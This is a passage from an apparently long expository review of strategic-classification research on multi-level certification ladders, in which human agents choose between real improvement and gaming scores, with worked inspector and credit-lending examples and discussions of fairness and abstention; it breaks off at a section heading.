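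Since x can take any value, a computer has to work with a grid of attribute values. Huang and colleagues join the grid points with straight lines and prove that the resulting error is at most c⁺Δx / (2(1 − β)), where Δx is the distance between neighbouring points. With a grid spacing of 0.1, the certificate's values would be off by at most 0.25, much less than the gap between studying and gaming.

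Once the body can predict the response to any ladder, it can discard the ladders that lead to gaming or leave the inspector short of M or the top grade, and choose the shortest one that remains. In principle there are infinitely many sets of thresholds to check, so Huang and colleagues use a formula or a step-by-step algorithm to find a ladder that works.

The equilibrium must also specify what an indifferent agent does. If the reward rate were 4 instead of 7.5, an inspector in grade 4 with an attribute of 60 could stay there without effort for 12 a year, worth 60 in total. Climbing would bring her 16 − 20 + 0.8 × 80, which is also 60. Huang and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent chooses improvement, so she climbs. If she didn't, the body would have to pay slightly more than 4. But there is no smallest number above 4, so there would be no lowest reward that makes her climb. Rasmusen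 calls this the *open-set problem*. In his example, a plaintiff offers a settlement that leaves the defendant indifferent between accepting and going to trial, and in equilibrium the defendant always accepts.

### What has to be optimal, and where

Subgame perfection requires the agent to do the best she can from every state, on every ladder. P(M, r) requires good results only on the ladder the principal chooses, and its conditions on the attribute and the top level apply only to agents who start at the bottom.

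Suppose a clerical error puts an inspector with an attribute of 10 in grade 5. She could study 70 points to stay there, for a total of 30 − 70 + 0.8 × 150 = 80. She gets more, 90.5, by making no effort, dropping to grade 4 and starting to study the following year, so subgame perfection requires her to do that. The body's long-run conditions do not apply to her, since no newcomer ever reaches grade 5 with an attribute of 10. If her best response had been to buy leaked answers, the equilibrium would still be subgame perfect, because subgame perfection requires only that her behaviour in every situation be in her own interest, whether or not it is honest.

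The condition that the agent never games is less clear, because the published P(M, r) doesn't specify a starting point for it. This matters because Huang and colleagues also prove that the top threshold of a ladder that solves P(M, r) can't be too low. Their proof considers an agent who starts one level below the top and would game her way up. If the condition applies in every state, this agent violates it. If it applies only to agents who started at the bottom, the proof also needs to show that one of them ends up in her position. Newcomers may have any attribute, so some very skilled ones will often pass through it on their way up without effort, but the published argument doesn't include this step.

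### Why it is not a repeated game in the textbook sense

Game theorists use "repeated game" more narrowly. In Manea's lecture slides, *Repeated Games* (2016), the players play the same game at every date and see everything anyone has done before. The inspector's case meets neither condition, because her test changes with her grade and her attribute, and nobody else sees what she did to pass it.

Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 6 Notes*, uses the term *dynamic game* only for a game whose underlying state changes over time as a result of the players' actions. Duke University's lecture slides *Repeated games* class both repeated and dynamic games as *stochastic games*, in which play moves between states. A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated game, and one with a single agent is a Markov decision process. The certificate has many states and, once the body has announced its ladder,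 a single agent. It is most accurately a leader–follower dynamic game, in which the body moves once and the agent then solves a Markov decision process.

This distinction affects what patience can achieve. In a standard repeated game, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation. Gitmez shows how a changing state can reverse this. An elite rules an absolute monarchy and would be better off under a constitutional one, but the middle class would then be in charge and would move to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite's yearly payoffs are 2 under the constitution, 1 under absolutism and 0 under democracy, conceding a constitution earns it 2 for one year and nothing afterwards, while refusing earns it 1 / (1 − β). It refuses whenever β is above one half, so a patient elite blocks a change that would at first have benefited both sides. On the ladder, patience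 favours honesty only because of how skill carries over from year to year.

In a textbook repeated game, patient players cooperate because anyone who cheats will lose the others' cooperation later. This can work even if players can't see cheating directly. MIT's *Repeated games* (2024) describes two players who both work until a public signal of their results turns out bad, and then both shirk forever. Because the signal is noisy, the punishment eventually starts even if nobody has shirked. The slides also describe a more tolerant version in which a bad signal triggers punishment only some of the time. Both versions work only if shirking makes a bad signal more likely.

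Gaming leaves no such trace in the certificate. The inspector who studied to raise her score from 50 to 60 scores 60 this year and next year, and so does the one who buys ten points this year and nine next year. As long as the second inspector keeps buying the points she lacks, no rule based on scores can punish her without also punishing her honest colleague. Scores exactly at the threshold aren't suspicious either, because honest inspectors have no reason to study past it.

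Even if the body could see gaming, the ladder could not include such a punishment, because its thresholds depend only on the inspector's current grade and not on how she got there. Gitmez calls strategies that depend only on the current state *Markov*, and notes that restricting players to them largely removes the effect of punishments. Relegation follows from a low score, whatever the reason for it, so it is not a punishment for gaming. An inspector who gamed last year is still at a disadvantage even if no one finds out, because she starts the next test nine points behind and has to learn or buy those points again.

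## Computed ladders and what happens when the principal's estimates are wrong

If the principal places each threshold where forgetting and the leg-up cancel, she can calculate the whole ladder from the formula μ_l = δ(l − 1) / (1 − γ), where μ_l is the threshold for level l. But that ladder isn't always the shortest one that works, and without a leg-up the formula puts every threshold at zero. Huang and colleagues therefore also compute ladders with what they call a greedy algorithm, which makes each step as high as possible without accounting for later steps. The algorithm still assumes that the agent is farsighted.

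### Building a ladder one threshold at a time

The algorithm works upwards from the bottom level:

1. Start with an agent who has no skill, at the lowest level, whose threshold is 0.
2. Choose a trial value for the next threshold, halfway between the lowest and highest values still in play.
3. Use value iteration to find the agent's best response to the ladder with the trial threshold on top.
4. Accept the trial value if she reaches it by improvement alone and would improve again a year later, after some forgetting, to keep her place.
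5. After an acceptance try a higher value, and after a rejection a lower one, until the range is narrower than the chosen precision.
6. Fix the threshold at the highest accepted value and move on to the next level. Stop when the top threshold reaches the target M, or when no higher threshold passes.

The certificate is simple enough to do this by hand. Its target is 80, and in units of $200 it has c⁺ = 1, c⁻ = 0.5, r = 7.5, β = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and δ = 2. Suppose the threshold for grade 2 is m. A newcomer with no skill studies m points in her first year and collects 7.5. In every later year she forgets a tenth of m, gets 2 points back from the leg-up, and studies the remaining 0.1m − 2. Her discounted total is

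7.5 − m + (0.8 / 0.2) × (7.5 − (0.1m − 2)) = 45.5 − 1.4m.

This falls to zero at m = 32.5, and with any higher threshold she would rather stay in the bottom grade. Gaming doesn't tempt her at 32.5, because a point gained by gaming would still add more effort in later study than it saves now. The same reasoning puts the next two thresholds at 65 and 97.5, so the algorithm needs four grades to reach 80, while the formula needs five. At this reward, no three-grade ladder can bring a complete beginner past 65.

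The shorter ladder is much worse for the newcomer. Climbing the five grades was worth 51.7 to her, or about $10,300, and climbing the four is worth nothing. She climbs only because the model assumes that an indifferent agent chooses improvement. (In practice the search stops a fraction below each limit, which leaves her a sliver of gain.)

Huang and colleagues prove that any ladder the algorithm returns satisfies the constraints of P(M, r) for every target up to its top threshold, so the agent climbs to the top, stays there and never games. Their proof adds one level at a time. If a beginner takes the quickest honest route up the existing ladder, adding a top level that passes step 4 gives her no reason to slow down or game on the way. Agents who start with more skill either reach the top without gaming or forget enough at the bottom to join the beginner's route.

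The theorem doesn't guarantee that the ladder will reach the principal's target or be the shortest possible, because choosing the highest acceptable threshold at one level may leave less room at the next. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment without a leg-up that shows this. They raised the cost of gaming step by step and recorded the highest attribute the algorithm could get from the agent. With c⁺ = 1, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, this attribute was zero when gaming cost less than 0.28. Just above that cost it became positive and rose, but at higher costs it sometimes fell again. With the best possible ladder it would never fall, because a higher gaming cost makes every dishonest plan worse and leaves the value of every honest plan unchanged, so a ladder that works at one gaming cost also works at any higher one. The dips therefore come from the algorithm, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

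They still find it useful because it is fast and, in practice, finds a working ladder in every case where they can prove that the formula gives one. It also shows how the thresholds depend on the agent. On five-level ladders without a leg-up, better retention and more patience raise every threshold, and better retention also widens the gaps between them. A higher cost of improvement lowers them all. A higher cost of gaming raises the upper thresholds only up to a point, beyond which they are limited by how much skill is worth maintaining for the agent. When Huang and colleagues varied patience and retention together and allowed up to 50 levels, they found no working ladder where both were low. A high value of either could make up for a low value of the other, but the attainable attribute rose steeply only where both were close to 1.

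### A lender in simulation

P(M, r) rejects any ladder on which the agent games, however little. For their main simulation, Huang and colleagues replace it with a score that lets the principal trade one aim against another. In each period she gets

- 1 point if the test result is the one the agent's true skill would have earned,
- plus 5 points for each unit of the agent's attribute,
- minus 0.01 times the reward rate times the agent's level.

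She discounts later periods by 0.95 and now chooses the reward rate as well as the thresholds.

The simulation models a lender whose customers move up from entry-level credit to mortgages. Customers can improve their finances or use tricks that raise only their credit scores. Their starting attributes come from real data on FICO scores, the most widely used American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Everything else is assumed, including the costs, a discount factor and retention factor of 0.8 each, and a leg-up of 0.01. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about real borrowers. Even the influence of the real data fades, because agents lose a fifth of what remains of their starting attributes each period.

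No formula gives the best design for this score, so Huang and colleagues use a black-box search called CMA-ES, which tries a batch of designs and draws the next batch from around those that score best. They run it for 30 rounds of ten designs at each ladder length from two to eight levels and keep the best result, which may not be the true optimum.

They do this for four combinations of costs. They prove that the agent never improves on any ladder if the net cost of a point of improvement, (1 − βγ)c⁺, exceeds c⁻. This net cost is c⁺ minus what the point saves her next period. Here βγ is 0.64, so the net cost is 36% of c⁺.

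| Case | c⁺ | c⁻ | (1 − βγ)c⁺ | Can improvement pay? | Levels | Reward rate | Top threshold | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.288 | Yes | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| II | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | Yes | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| III | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.288 | Yes | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| IV | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | No | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

Huang and colleagues compare Case I to learning a language, where study is accessible and fluency is hard to fake. In Cases I to III, an agent who starts with no skill improves honestly to the top level. In Case IV, she games her way to the fifth of eight levels and stays there without improving. The leg-up at that level would sustain an attribute of only 0.2.

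These ladders are very different from the ones the formula gives. With a leg-up of 0.01, the formula spaces thresholds 0.05 apart, so a principal following it would need more than 200 levels to reach the top threshold of Case I. The search reaches it in six levels by setting thresholds far above what the leg-up can sustain and rewarding the agent enough to make up the difference. At the top level of Case I, the agent has to relearn about 2.1 points every period.

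The search can choose such generous rewards because they barely reduce the principal's utility. In Case I, they lower it by at most about 2 points out of 630. Correct decisions can't add more than 20 points, since a stream of one point per period is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Nearly all the rest comes from the agent's skill, so this principal would accept a lot of gaming in exchange for a more skilled agent.

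### Why cheap gaming leads to two levels

In Case III both kinds of effort have low costs, as in a simple task that is also easy to fake. Huang and colleagues explain the single high threshold as a way to discourage gaming over repeated tests. An agent with no skill who faked the whole score would incur a cost of 0.4 × 11.98 = 4.79 in every period for a reward of 4.48, a net loss each time. If she improves instead, her cost is 9.58 in the first period but only about 1.9 in each later period, to replace the skill she forgets. That leaves her about 2.6 per later period, which eventually more than makes up for the initial cost. There is also no intermediate level with a lower threshold that she could fake at a lower cost.

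This last advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an intermediate level would also carry a smaller reward. The utilities in Cases I to III differ by less than 0.3%, so an approximate search may not rank them reliably. The simulation shows that one high threshold can be enough when gaming takes little effort, but it is weaker evidence that two levels are better than three or four.

### The leg-up as a substitute for study

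Huang and colleagues say that a moderate leg-up encourages improvement, while a strong one reduces the honest share of effort. They test this with a retention factor of 0.7, c⁺ = 1 and c⁻ = 0.5, and the principal chooses the best ladder for each size of leg-up. The average attribute is higher with a moderate leg-up than with none. But even a small leg-up lowers the honest share of the agent's effort, which falls from about 40% without a leg-up to between 15% and 25% with a leg-up of 0.1 to 0.3, and is lowest at 0.5. When a high level itself makes the agent better, she has less need to study to stay there. A stronger leg-up therefore suits a principal who mainly wants skill, but may not suit one who wants honest tests.

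In Huang and colleagues' matching test for retention, all effort is honest at γ = 0.9, and the honest share settles between 10% and 40% at 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.4 and 0.5, they report agents swinging between pure improvement and pure gaming. But at those values (1 − βγ)c⁺ is 0.68 and 0.60, both above the gaming cost of 0.5, and by their theorem such agents never improve. The honest share is improvement divided by total effort, so it is undefined in a period without effort. If the simulation counted idle periods as honest, that would explain the swings, but Huang and colleagues don't say how they treated those periods.

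### Planning for the wrong agent

All of this assumes that the principal knows the agent's costs, patience and retention. To test how much that matters, Huang and colleagues give the principal in Case I one wrong value at a time. She searches for the best ladder using that value, and then agents with the true values respond to the ladder. The table gives the utility she loses compared with a principal who knows the true values. The share of gaming is in brackets where any agents were gaming at the end.

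| What the principal misjudges | 30% too low | 10% too low | 10% too high | 30% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention factor γ | 0.2% | 0.4% | 82.4% (100%) | 81.3% (100%) |
| Discount factor β | 0.1% | 0.0% | 32.8% (28%) | 50.9% (100%) |
| Improvement cost c⁺ | 15.2% (99%) | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaming cost c⁻ | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| Leg-up δ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results are very lopsided. A principal who thinks agents retain 88% of their skill, when they really retain 80%, loses more than four fifths of her utility, and every agent ends up gaming. If she errs by the same amount in the other direction, she hardly notices. (The last column is doubtful for retention and patience, because 30% above 0.8 is 1.04 and the model requires both to be below 1. Huang and colleagues don't explain what they did about this.)

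They trace the three serious failures to one cause. The principal builds a ladder for an agent who remembers more, waits more patiently or learns with less effort than the real one, so she sets thresholds that the real agent would find too much work to maintain honestly. Once the agent expects to lose the level anyway, lasting skill is no longer worth the extra effort, and the agent games the score whenever a reward takes little effort to reach.

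The row for gaming costs supports this explanation. When the principal overestimates c⁻ by 30%, she believes that gaming costs 0.91 and improvement 0.8, and so that agents have no reason to game. Gaming is more tempting than she thinks, but no agent games, because she is right about the cost of improvement. When she instead underestimates c⁺ by 30%, she again believes that improvement is cheaper, but 99% of agents end up gaming. Underestimating the cost of improvement therefore does more damage than overestimating the cost of gaming.

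Retention and patience enter the condition for honest effort only as the product βγ, so a 10% error in either has the same effect on that condition. But the principal loses two and a half times as much from the error in retention. A likely reason is that only this error changes how much skill the principal expects agents to replace each period. A principal who estimates retention at 0.88 when it is 0.80 expects agents to replace 12% of their skill each period, when they have to replace 20%.

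The same thing happens on the greedy ladder for the certificate, where a beginner only just breaks even by climbing. If the body believes that inspectors retain 92% of their skill instead of 90%, it sets the threshold for grade 2 at 34.5. Climbing would then leave a beginner about 2.8 worse off, so she stays at the bottom. If the body believes they retain 88%, it sets the threshold at 30.7. She climbs and ends up about 2.5 better off, and the body still needs only four grades to reach its target.

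Huang and colleagues recommend cautiously assuming that agents are more forgetful, less patient and slower to improve than the best estimate suggests. In the simulation, this lowers utility by at most 0.4%. The loss would probably be larger elsewhere, because the simulated principal can plan for a forgetful agent by offering a higher reward, which barely lowers utility. In P(M, r) the reward rate is fixed, so she would have to put the thresholds closer together and use more levels, or settle for a lower target.

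Two other reassuring results also depend on the set-up. Errors in the leg-up do no harm here because a leg-up of 0.01 hardly affects anything. On the certificate, where the leg-up determines the thresholds, the body would have to be more careful. Huang and colleagues estimate that a principal who uses the formula can tolerate errors of 30% to 50% in the parameters. That estimate does not cover even a 10% error in retention. They did not test several errors at once or repeat the exercise in Case III, where the gaming cost is much closer to the limit.

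### One ladder for people who differ

A certifying body uses the same ladder for all its inspectors, even though their memory and costs differ. If it knows the average retention exactly, that figure is still too high for everyone who forgets faster than average. The errors in the table can therefore come from differences between people as well as from the principal's mistakes. The simulated agents differ only in their starting skill, so the simulation doesn't show how inspectors whose memory and costs vary would respond. Still, the cautious rule suggests planning for the inspectors who find it hardest to keep up.

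The conditions of P(M, r) apply whatever skill an agent starts with, and Huang and colleagues say this gives groups with different starting points equal long-term outcomes. The guarantee doesn't equalize what people spend to reach those outcomes. On the five-grade certificate, an inspector who starts with an attribute of 20 is $4,000 better off than one who starts at 0, because she has 20 fewer points to learn.

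There is no such guarantee for people with different costs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may disadvantage groups for whom effort is expensive. Suppose a point of real skill costs one inspector $240 instead of $200, perhaps because she lives far from the building sites. She will still climb the five-grade ladder honestly, but she will stay at the bottom of the four-grade ladder, because its thresholds leave no room for costs above the estimate. If the cost is $400, her (1 − βγ)c⁺ is 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 she pays for leaked answers, and she will not study under any ladder. Nor will an inspector with normal study costs whose friend sells her answers at half price, since she can buy her way up instead.

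Hu and colleagues show who gains and who loses when gaming costs differ and the decision-maker has to use one threshold for everyone. In the single-year certificate example, a threshold of 75 passed exactly those inspectors with an attribute above 60. If some inspectors have fewer contacts and pay $150 for each fake point instead of $100, they buy at most ten points instead of fifteen, so the right threshold for them is 70. If the body sets a threshold of 72 for everyone, well-connected inspectors pass from 57 upwards, including some who aren't qualified, while the others pass only from 62, so some who are qualified fail.

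Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Whatever weight the decision-maker gives to each kind of error, her best threshold lies between the two groups' ideal ones. Any unqualified people she admits are from the group with low costs, and any qualified people she rejects are from the group with high costs. Moving the threshold between the two ideals trades one kind of error for the other, but both kinds favour the low-cost group.

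Hu and colleagues give an example in which a subsidy for the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. The decision-maker starts with a threshold of 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. She then pays 44% of that group's manipulation costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. Some of its qualified members now fail, and those who still pass pay more than before despite the subsidy. The advantaged group faces the higher threshold without a subsidy. Hu and colleagues note that the decision-maker could prevent this by promising to classify people as she did before the subsidy.

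Hu and colleagues suspect that the problem could get worse on a ladder that gets people to improve. If only some people have the means to improve, the resulting gap in skill is real, so decisions based on it will look justified.

Milli and colleagues find that the social burden, the cost to people who were already qualified, can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution makes its decisions more accurate. A ladder adds to the burden by making qualified people wait. An inspector who joins the five-grade certificate with an attribute of 80 already qualifies for grade 5, but she can rise only one grade a year. She spends three years in grades 2 to 4, where the leg-up is too small to maintain her skill. By the fourth year her attribute is down to about 69.5, and she has to study 10.5 points, at a cost of $2,100, to enter grade 5.

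An institution could instead set a separate threshold for each group, where the law allows it. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh examine how this affects whether people improve or manipulate. In their credit-score simulation, 34% of African American and 76% of white borrowers are qualified, and both groups have the same costs. A fairness rule that requires equal acceptance rates leads the lender to lower the threshold for African American applicants and raise it for white applicants. If the lender ignores how applicants will respond, it lowers the threshold for African American applicants so far that many pass without doing anything and others can pass by manipulating. Fewer of them improve than would without the fairness rule. A lender who anticipates the responses lowers the threshold only modestly, and both groups end up more qualified than under the lender who ignores them. A lower threshold therefore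 reduces the burden on a disadvantaged group, but one that is too low removes the reason to improve.

### Learning the costs from behaviour

A principal who doesn't know her agents' costs could try to learn them by watching how people respond. The best-known work on this is *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2018). According to Hu and colleagues, agents in this setting arrive one after another, each with her own manipulation costs, which the decision-maker doesn't know in advance. This suits a lender who sees a stream of new applicants, but it doesn't cover an inspector who takes the test every year and plans ahead. Because each person responds only once, patience and retention, the two quantities that are most dangerous to overestimate, have no role.

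*Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021), which Huang and colleagues also cite, shows that a decision-maker can learn which features to reward so that improvement raises an agent's score the most for a given effort. This works only if some combination of features has that effect, so it can't be used for the certificate, which has only a single score.

Honest and bought scores look the same, so the body could learn very little from the ladder's results about what inspectors paid or how much they remember. It would learn more about retention by retesting inspectors a year after a course, with new questions and nothing at stake.

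Farsighted agents make learning harder in another way. If inspectors know that the body will use their results to adjust the ladder, they have a reason to seem forgetful or slow to learn, because a cautious body would respond with smaller steps or larger rewards. The body can avoid this by learning from one cohort and setting a fixed ladder for the next, as long as the first cohort has nothing to gain from the thresholds that later inspectors will face.

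## Leaving some results undecided, and tests that make random errors

On the certificate, an inspector who scores between her own threshold and the next one keeps her grade. Huang and colleagues borrow this middle outcome from *selective classification*, in which a decision-maker may leave a case undecided when she isn't confident enough. A bank might approve the clearly sound loan applications, refuse the clearly unsound ones and send the rest to a loan officer. The bank makes fewer mistakes in the cases it decides by formula, but has to pay the loan officer to review the others.

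Suppose each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and each undecided case as a loss of 0.3. If nobody changes their score, the principal's best rule is to leave a case undecided whenever her chance of getting it wrong is above 30%. But people who know the rule may raise their scores to avoid an undecided result, and she has to plan for that too.

### A single test with an undecided band

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study a single test of this kind. The principal announces which scores pass, which fail and which she will leave undecided. The agent can fake her score but cannot improve. She benefits only from a pass, so an undecided result is as bad for her as a failure.

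They prove that the undecided option never hurts a principal who uses it optimally, since she can choose not to use it. They also prove that, if her classifier ranks people correctly, expecting them to fake never gives her a reason to leave fewer cases undecided.

In their worked example, agents are spread evenly over attributes from −2 to 2. Those above 0 are qualified, and the pass mark is fixed at 0. The principal chooses a number T and leaves every score within T of the pass mark undecided, so an agent needs a score of T to pass. An agent gains 1 from passing and loses (d/K)² from faking a distance d, so no one would fake a distance greater than K.

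Let K be 1 and let an undecided case cost the principal 0.3. Without the option, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes a score of 0 and passes. They are a quarter of all agents, so the principal's loss is 0.25. Her best band has T = 1. An unqualified agent would then have to fake more than 1 to pass, which costs more than passing is worth, so none tries. The principal leaves those between −1 and 0 undecided, and her loss falls to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

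The total amount of faking and its total cost stay the same, however. Qualified agents between 0 and 1, who used to pass without effort, now have to fake a score of 1, and they cover the same distances that the unqualified agents covered before. Alkarmi and colleagues measure only the faking of unqualified agents, which falls to zero.

The single-year certificate shifted the burden in the same way when the body raised its threshold from 60 to 75. Raising the pass mark would work better here too, because with a pass mark of 1 and no undecided band, the same people would pass, everyone else would correctly fail, and the principal's loss would be zero. The band is useful in this example because the principal cannot move the pass mark, which may be realistic where a law or a professional standard sets it.

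Whether the option deters unqualified agents depends on how far they are willing to fake. The table shows the distance they fake, averaged over all agents.

| Furthest anyone would fake (K) | No undecided option | Undecided case costs less than 0.5 | Undecided case costs more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.586 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.031 | 1.148 |

When faking is hard (K up to 2), the option to leave some results undecided always reduces it. When faking is easier, the option still means that fewer unqualified agents fake, but those who do have to raise their scores further. Above a K of about 2.8 in the third column, or 2.3 in the last, this outweighs the drop in numbers and total faking rises. If K is above 4, every unqualified agent can reach any score on the scale, so the option no longer reduces the principal's loss.

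Alkarmi and colleagues also simulated a version in which attributes predict qualification less reliably, with 100,000 agents for each band they tried. The principal's best band was consistently wider when agents could fake. Leaving results undecided did most to limit the damage from faking when faking had a moderate cost, and did very little when that cost was close to zero or prohibitively high.

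### Staying put on the ladder

On a ladder, an inspector with an undecided result keeps her grade and its pay, so an undecided result is no longer as bad for her as a failure. This changes how much she will spend on leaked answers. In units of $200, each grade of the certificate pays 7.5 more than the one below, and leaked answers cost 0.5 per point. If an inspector in grade 3 already scores enough to keep her grade and considers only this year's pay, she will buy up to 15 points to gain the 7.5 from a promotion. If the body removes the middle outcome, so that anyone who misses the threshold for grade 4 drops to grade 2, reaching the threshold is worth 15 to her and she will buy up to 30 points.

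The higher stakes also make honest effort more worthwhile, so this calculation doesn't show which kind of effort prevails over many years. Huang and colleagues compare the two designs in their simulated lender. In the two-outcome design, each level has one threshold, and the agent moves up if she reaches it and down if she doesn't. They search for the best ladder of two to eight levels under each design, using the Case I values for everything except the cost of gaming, which they vary from 0.1 to 0.9.

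With these values, improvement can be worthwhile only if gaming costs more than 0.288 per point. At gaming costs of about 0.3 to 0.4, all agents game under the two-outcome design and none do under the three-outcome design. The designs perform similarly below 0.3, and the difference disappears above 0.5. Huang and colleagues describe the middle outcome as a buffer. An agent who isn't ready for promotion can wait at her current level, whereas under the two-outcome design she has to pass the threshold or lose her level.

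Eliminating all this gaming raises the principal's utility by less than 2%, from about 769 with two outcomes to about 783 with three. As in the main simulation, correct decisions can add at most 20 points to her utility, and nearly all the rest comes from the agent's skill.

The same arithmetic suggests that the agents who gamed were also improving. An agent who only games loses a fifth of her skill each period, so even if every agent had started with the highest possible score, pure gaming would have given the principal a utility of at most about 220. For the principal's utility to reach 769, the agents must have kept up a high level of real skill while also gaming.

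There are also reasons to doubt that the middle outcome is "essential" near the limit, as Huang and colleagues conclude. At a gaming cost of 0.4, the settings are those of Case III, where their main simulation found that the best ladder has two levels and leads to honest improvement. A two-level ladder has no middle outcome, because an agent either reaches the single threshold or she doesn't. A principal restricted to two outcomes could therefore have used that very ladder and had no gaming. (The main simulation also gives a utility of 628.8 for Case III, well below both of the new figures, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

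A similar doubt applies to longer ladders, because an inspector who moves up every year and then holds the top grade never gets the middle outcome, staying in the same grade, on the way up. Removing that outcome doesn't change her payoff and can't improve her alternatives, so if climbing honestly was her best plan before, it still is. This assumes that she can stay in the top grade by passing its test, which Huang and colleagues don't spell out for the two-outcome design. The search may have missed good two-outcome ladders, since it is approximate and finding them would have added little utility. The middle outcome should matter more for people who settle halfway up the ladder or who can fall through bad luck.

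### A test with luck in it

So far an inspector who scores 60 against a threshold of 60 has known that she will pass. In their companion paper, Huang and colleagues make the result random. The agent's attribute, her two kinds of effort and her forgetting work as before, but higher levels give no leg-up. Each level l has one threshold, μ_l. From a score of z, the principal calculates the probability that the agent meets the standard of her level:

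η = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(z − μ_l))).

The number α measures how sharply the test separates scores above the threshold from scores below it. The three outcomes then have these probabilities:

- no change: h = 4η(1 − η)
- promotion: (1 − h)η
- relegation: (1 − h)(1 − η)

With α = 4, they work out as follows.

| Score relative to the threshold | η | Promotion | No change | Relegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
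| 0.55 below | 0.10 | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Exactly on it | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.21 above | 0.70 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| 0.55 above | 0.90 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| 1.15 above | 0.99 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

A score on the threshold always leaves the agent where she is, because the principal is least sure there. A score slightly above the threshold is riskier, because it carries a small chance of relegation. An agent who wants promotion has to clear the threshold by a margin, and even then promotion isn't guaranteed.

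Huang and colleagues calculate how large a margin a greedy agent, who considers only the current period, should aim for. On any level between the bottom and the top, her expected gain is the reward rate times the difference between her chances of promotion and relegation, minus the cost of her effort. With the probabilities above, that difference is (2η − 1)³. Suppose the reward rate is 1, α is 4, and improving is her only option, at a cost of 0.80 a point. Her best choice is then to score 0.79 above the threshold, which gives her an 81% chance of promotion and a 3% chance of relegation.

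She aims for this same score wherever she starts, unless she starts too far down. If her attribute is more than 1.40 below the threshold, the effort costs more than it is worth and she does nothing. Writing A_l for the score she aims at and B_l for the lowest attribute from which she tries, her best reply is

effort = A_l − x if B_l ≤ x < A_l, and otherwise zero.

This formula assumes that aiming for promotion is worth more to her than merely avoiding relegation. When the reward is too low for that, agents near the threshold may try for promotion while those further down make just enough effort to stay where they are.

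An agent who can only game, at 0.75 a point, behaves similarly. She aims for a score 0.81 above the threshold and tries if she starts no more than 1.56 below it.

An agent at the top level cannot be promoted. With the same figures, the honest agent there aims for a score 0.16 below the threshold. At that score, the result is "no change" 91% of the time and relegation 6% of the time, and the effort of scoring higher would outweigh the benefit of a lower risk of relegation.

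### Steps small enough to keep climbing

For an honest greedy agent to keep studying, each test must be within her reach after a period of forgetting. Huang and colleagues say that a ladder has *incremental thresholds* if it meets three conditions:

- **B_1 ≤ 0.** A beginner with no skill finds it worthwhile to study.
- **A_1 < A_2 < … < A_L.** Each level leads her to aim higher than the last.
- **γA_l ≥ B_l and γA_l ≥ B_(l+1).** After forgetting, she is still close enough to go on studying, whether she stayed at her level or moved up. (At the top level only the first part applies.)

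The third condition limits how high a ladder can go, because an agent with more skill also forgets more. With γ = 0.9 and the figures above, no intermediate threshold can exceed about 21.

The second condition is harder to satisfy at the top of the ladder, where the agent aims lower relative to the threshold. In the example she aims for 0.79 above the second-highest threshold but 0.16 below the highest, so the last step has to be larger than 0.94 even if all the others are much smaller. Huang and colleagues run into this problem when they simulate ladders with many levels, and they drop the condition for the last step, so the simulated ladders don't always satisfy the conditions of their theorems.

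### Two habits compared

The theorems compare a greedy agent who never games with one who never improves. On a ladder with incremental thresholds, the agent who never improves has a long-run average skill of zero, because she forgets a tenth of her remaining skill each period and replaces none of it. The agent who never games has an average skill of at least γ times the lowest score she ever aims at.

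The two agents also spend their time at different levels. The honest agent is mostly at or near the top, and the share of time she spends at lower levels falls exponentially with distance from the top, by a factor of about 23 per level in the example. The gamer hovers around the highest level at which someone with no skill still finds faking worthwhile. Above that level she gives up and usually drops back, and below it she fakes a score high enough to move up again. With the figures above, she fakes only where the threshold is at most 1.56.

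She is therefore stuck about halfway up a ladder whose top threshold is 3. There she has to fake her entire score at every test. With a threshold of 1.5, this costs her about 1.7 a period. The honest agent at the top aims for 2.84 and forgets 0.28 of it, which costs her 0.23 to relearn.

The last theorem states how small the steps must be for the honest agent to earn more on average. Huang and colleagues explain that small steps keep the effort at each test low while skill accumulates, but that the condition fails if the reward is very large or gaming takes far less effort than improving.

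For the figures above, the theorem's limit on the step size is slightly below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that in every period the honest agent has to make the longest climb she would ever attempt, which is 2.19 points in this example, but she normally needs to relearn only a fraction of that. A ladder can therefore reward honesty even when its steps exceed the theorem's limit.

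The simulations provide more direct evidence. They use γ = 0.9, a reward rate of 1, and costs of 0.75 for gaming and 0.80 for improvement. Each run lasts 10,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues average the last 2,000 steps over 30 runs. With the top threshold fixed at 3, the honest agent reaches higher levels and earns more than the gamer once there are about four levels. With a different formula for the chance of "no change", based on absolute values, she needs about seven levels to do so. Higher rewards raise both agents' levels but narrow the honest agent's lead in earnings. A sharper test helps the honest agent more consistently than it helps the gamer.

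These settings favour honesty. The comparison uses undiscounted long-run averages, which leave out the honest agent's initial cost of acquiring her skill. Gaming also costs only about 6% less than improvement, compared with 50% less for the certificate. Under the main model's condition, improvement can be worthwhile at these costs for anyone with a discount factor above 0.07, which includes people who care very little about next year.

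### When a little honesty backfires

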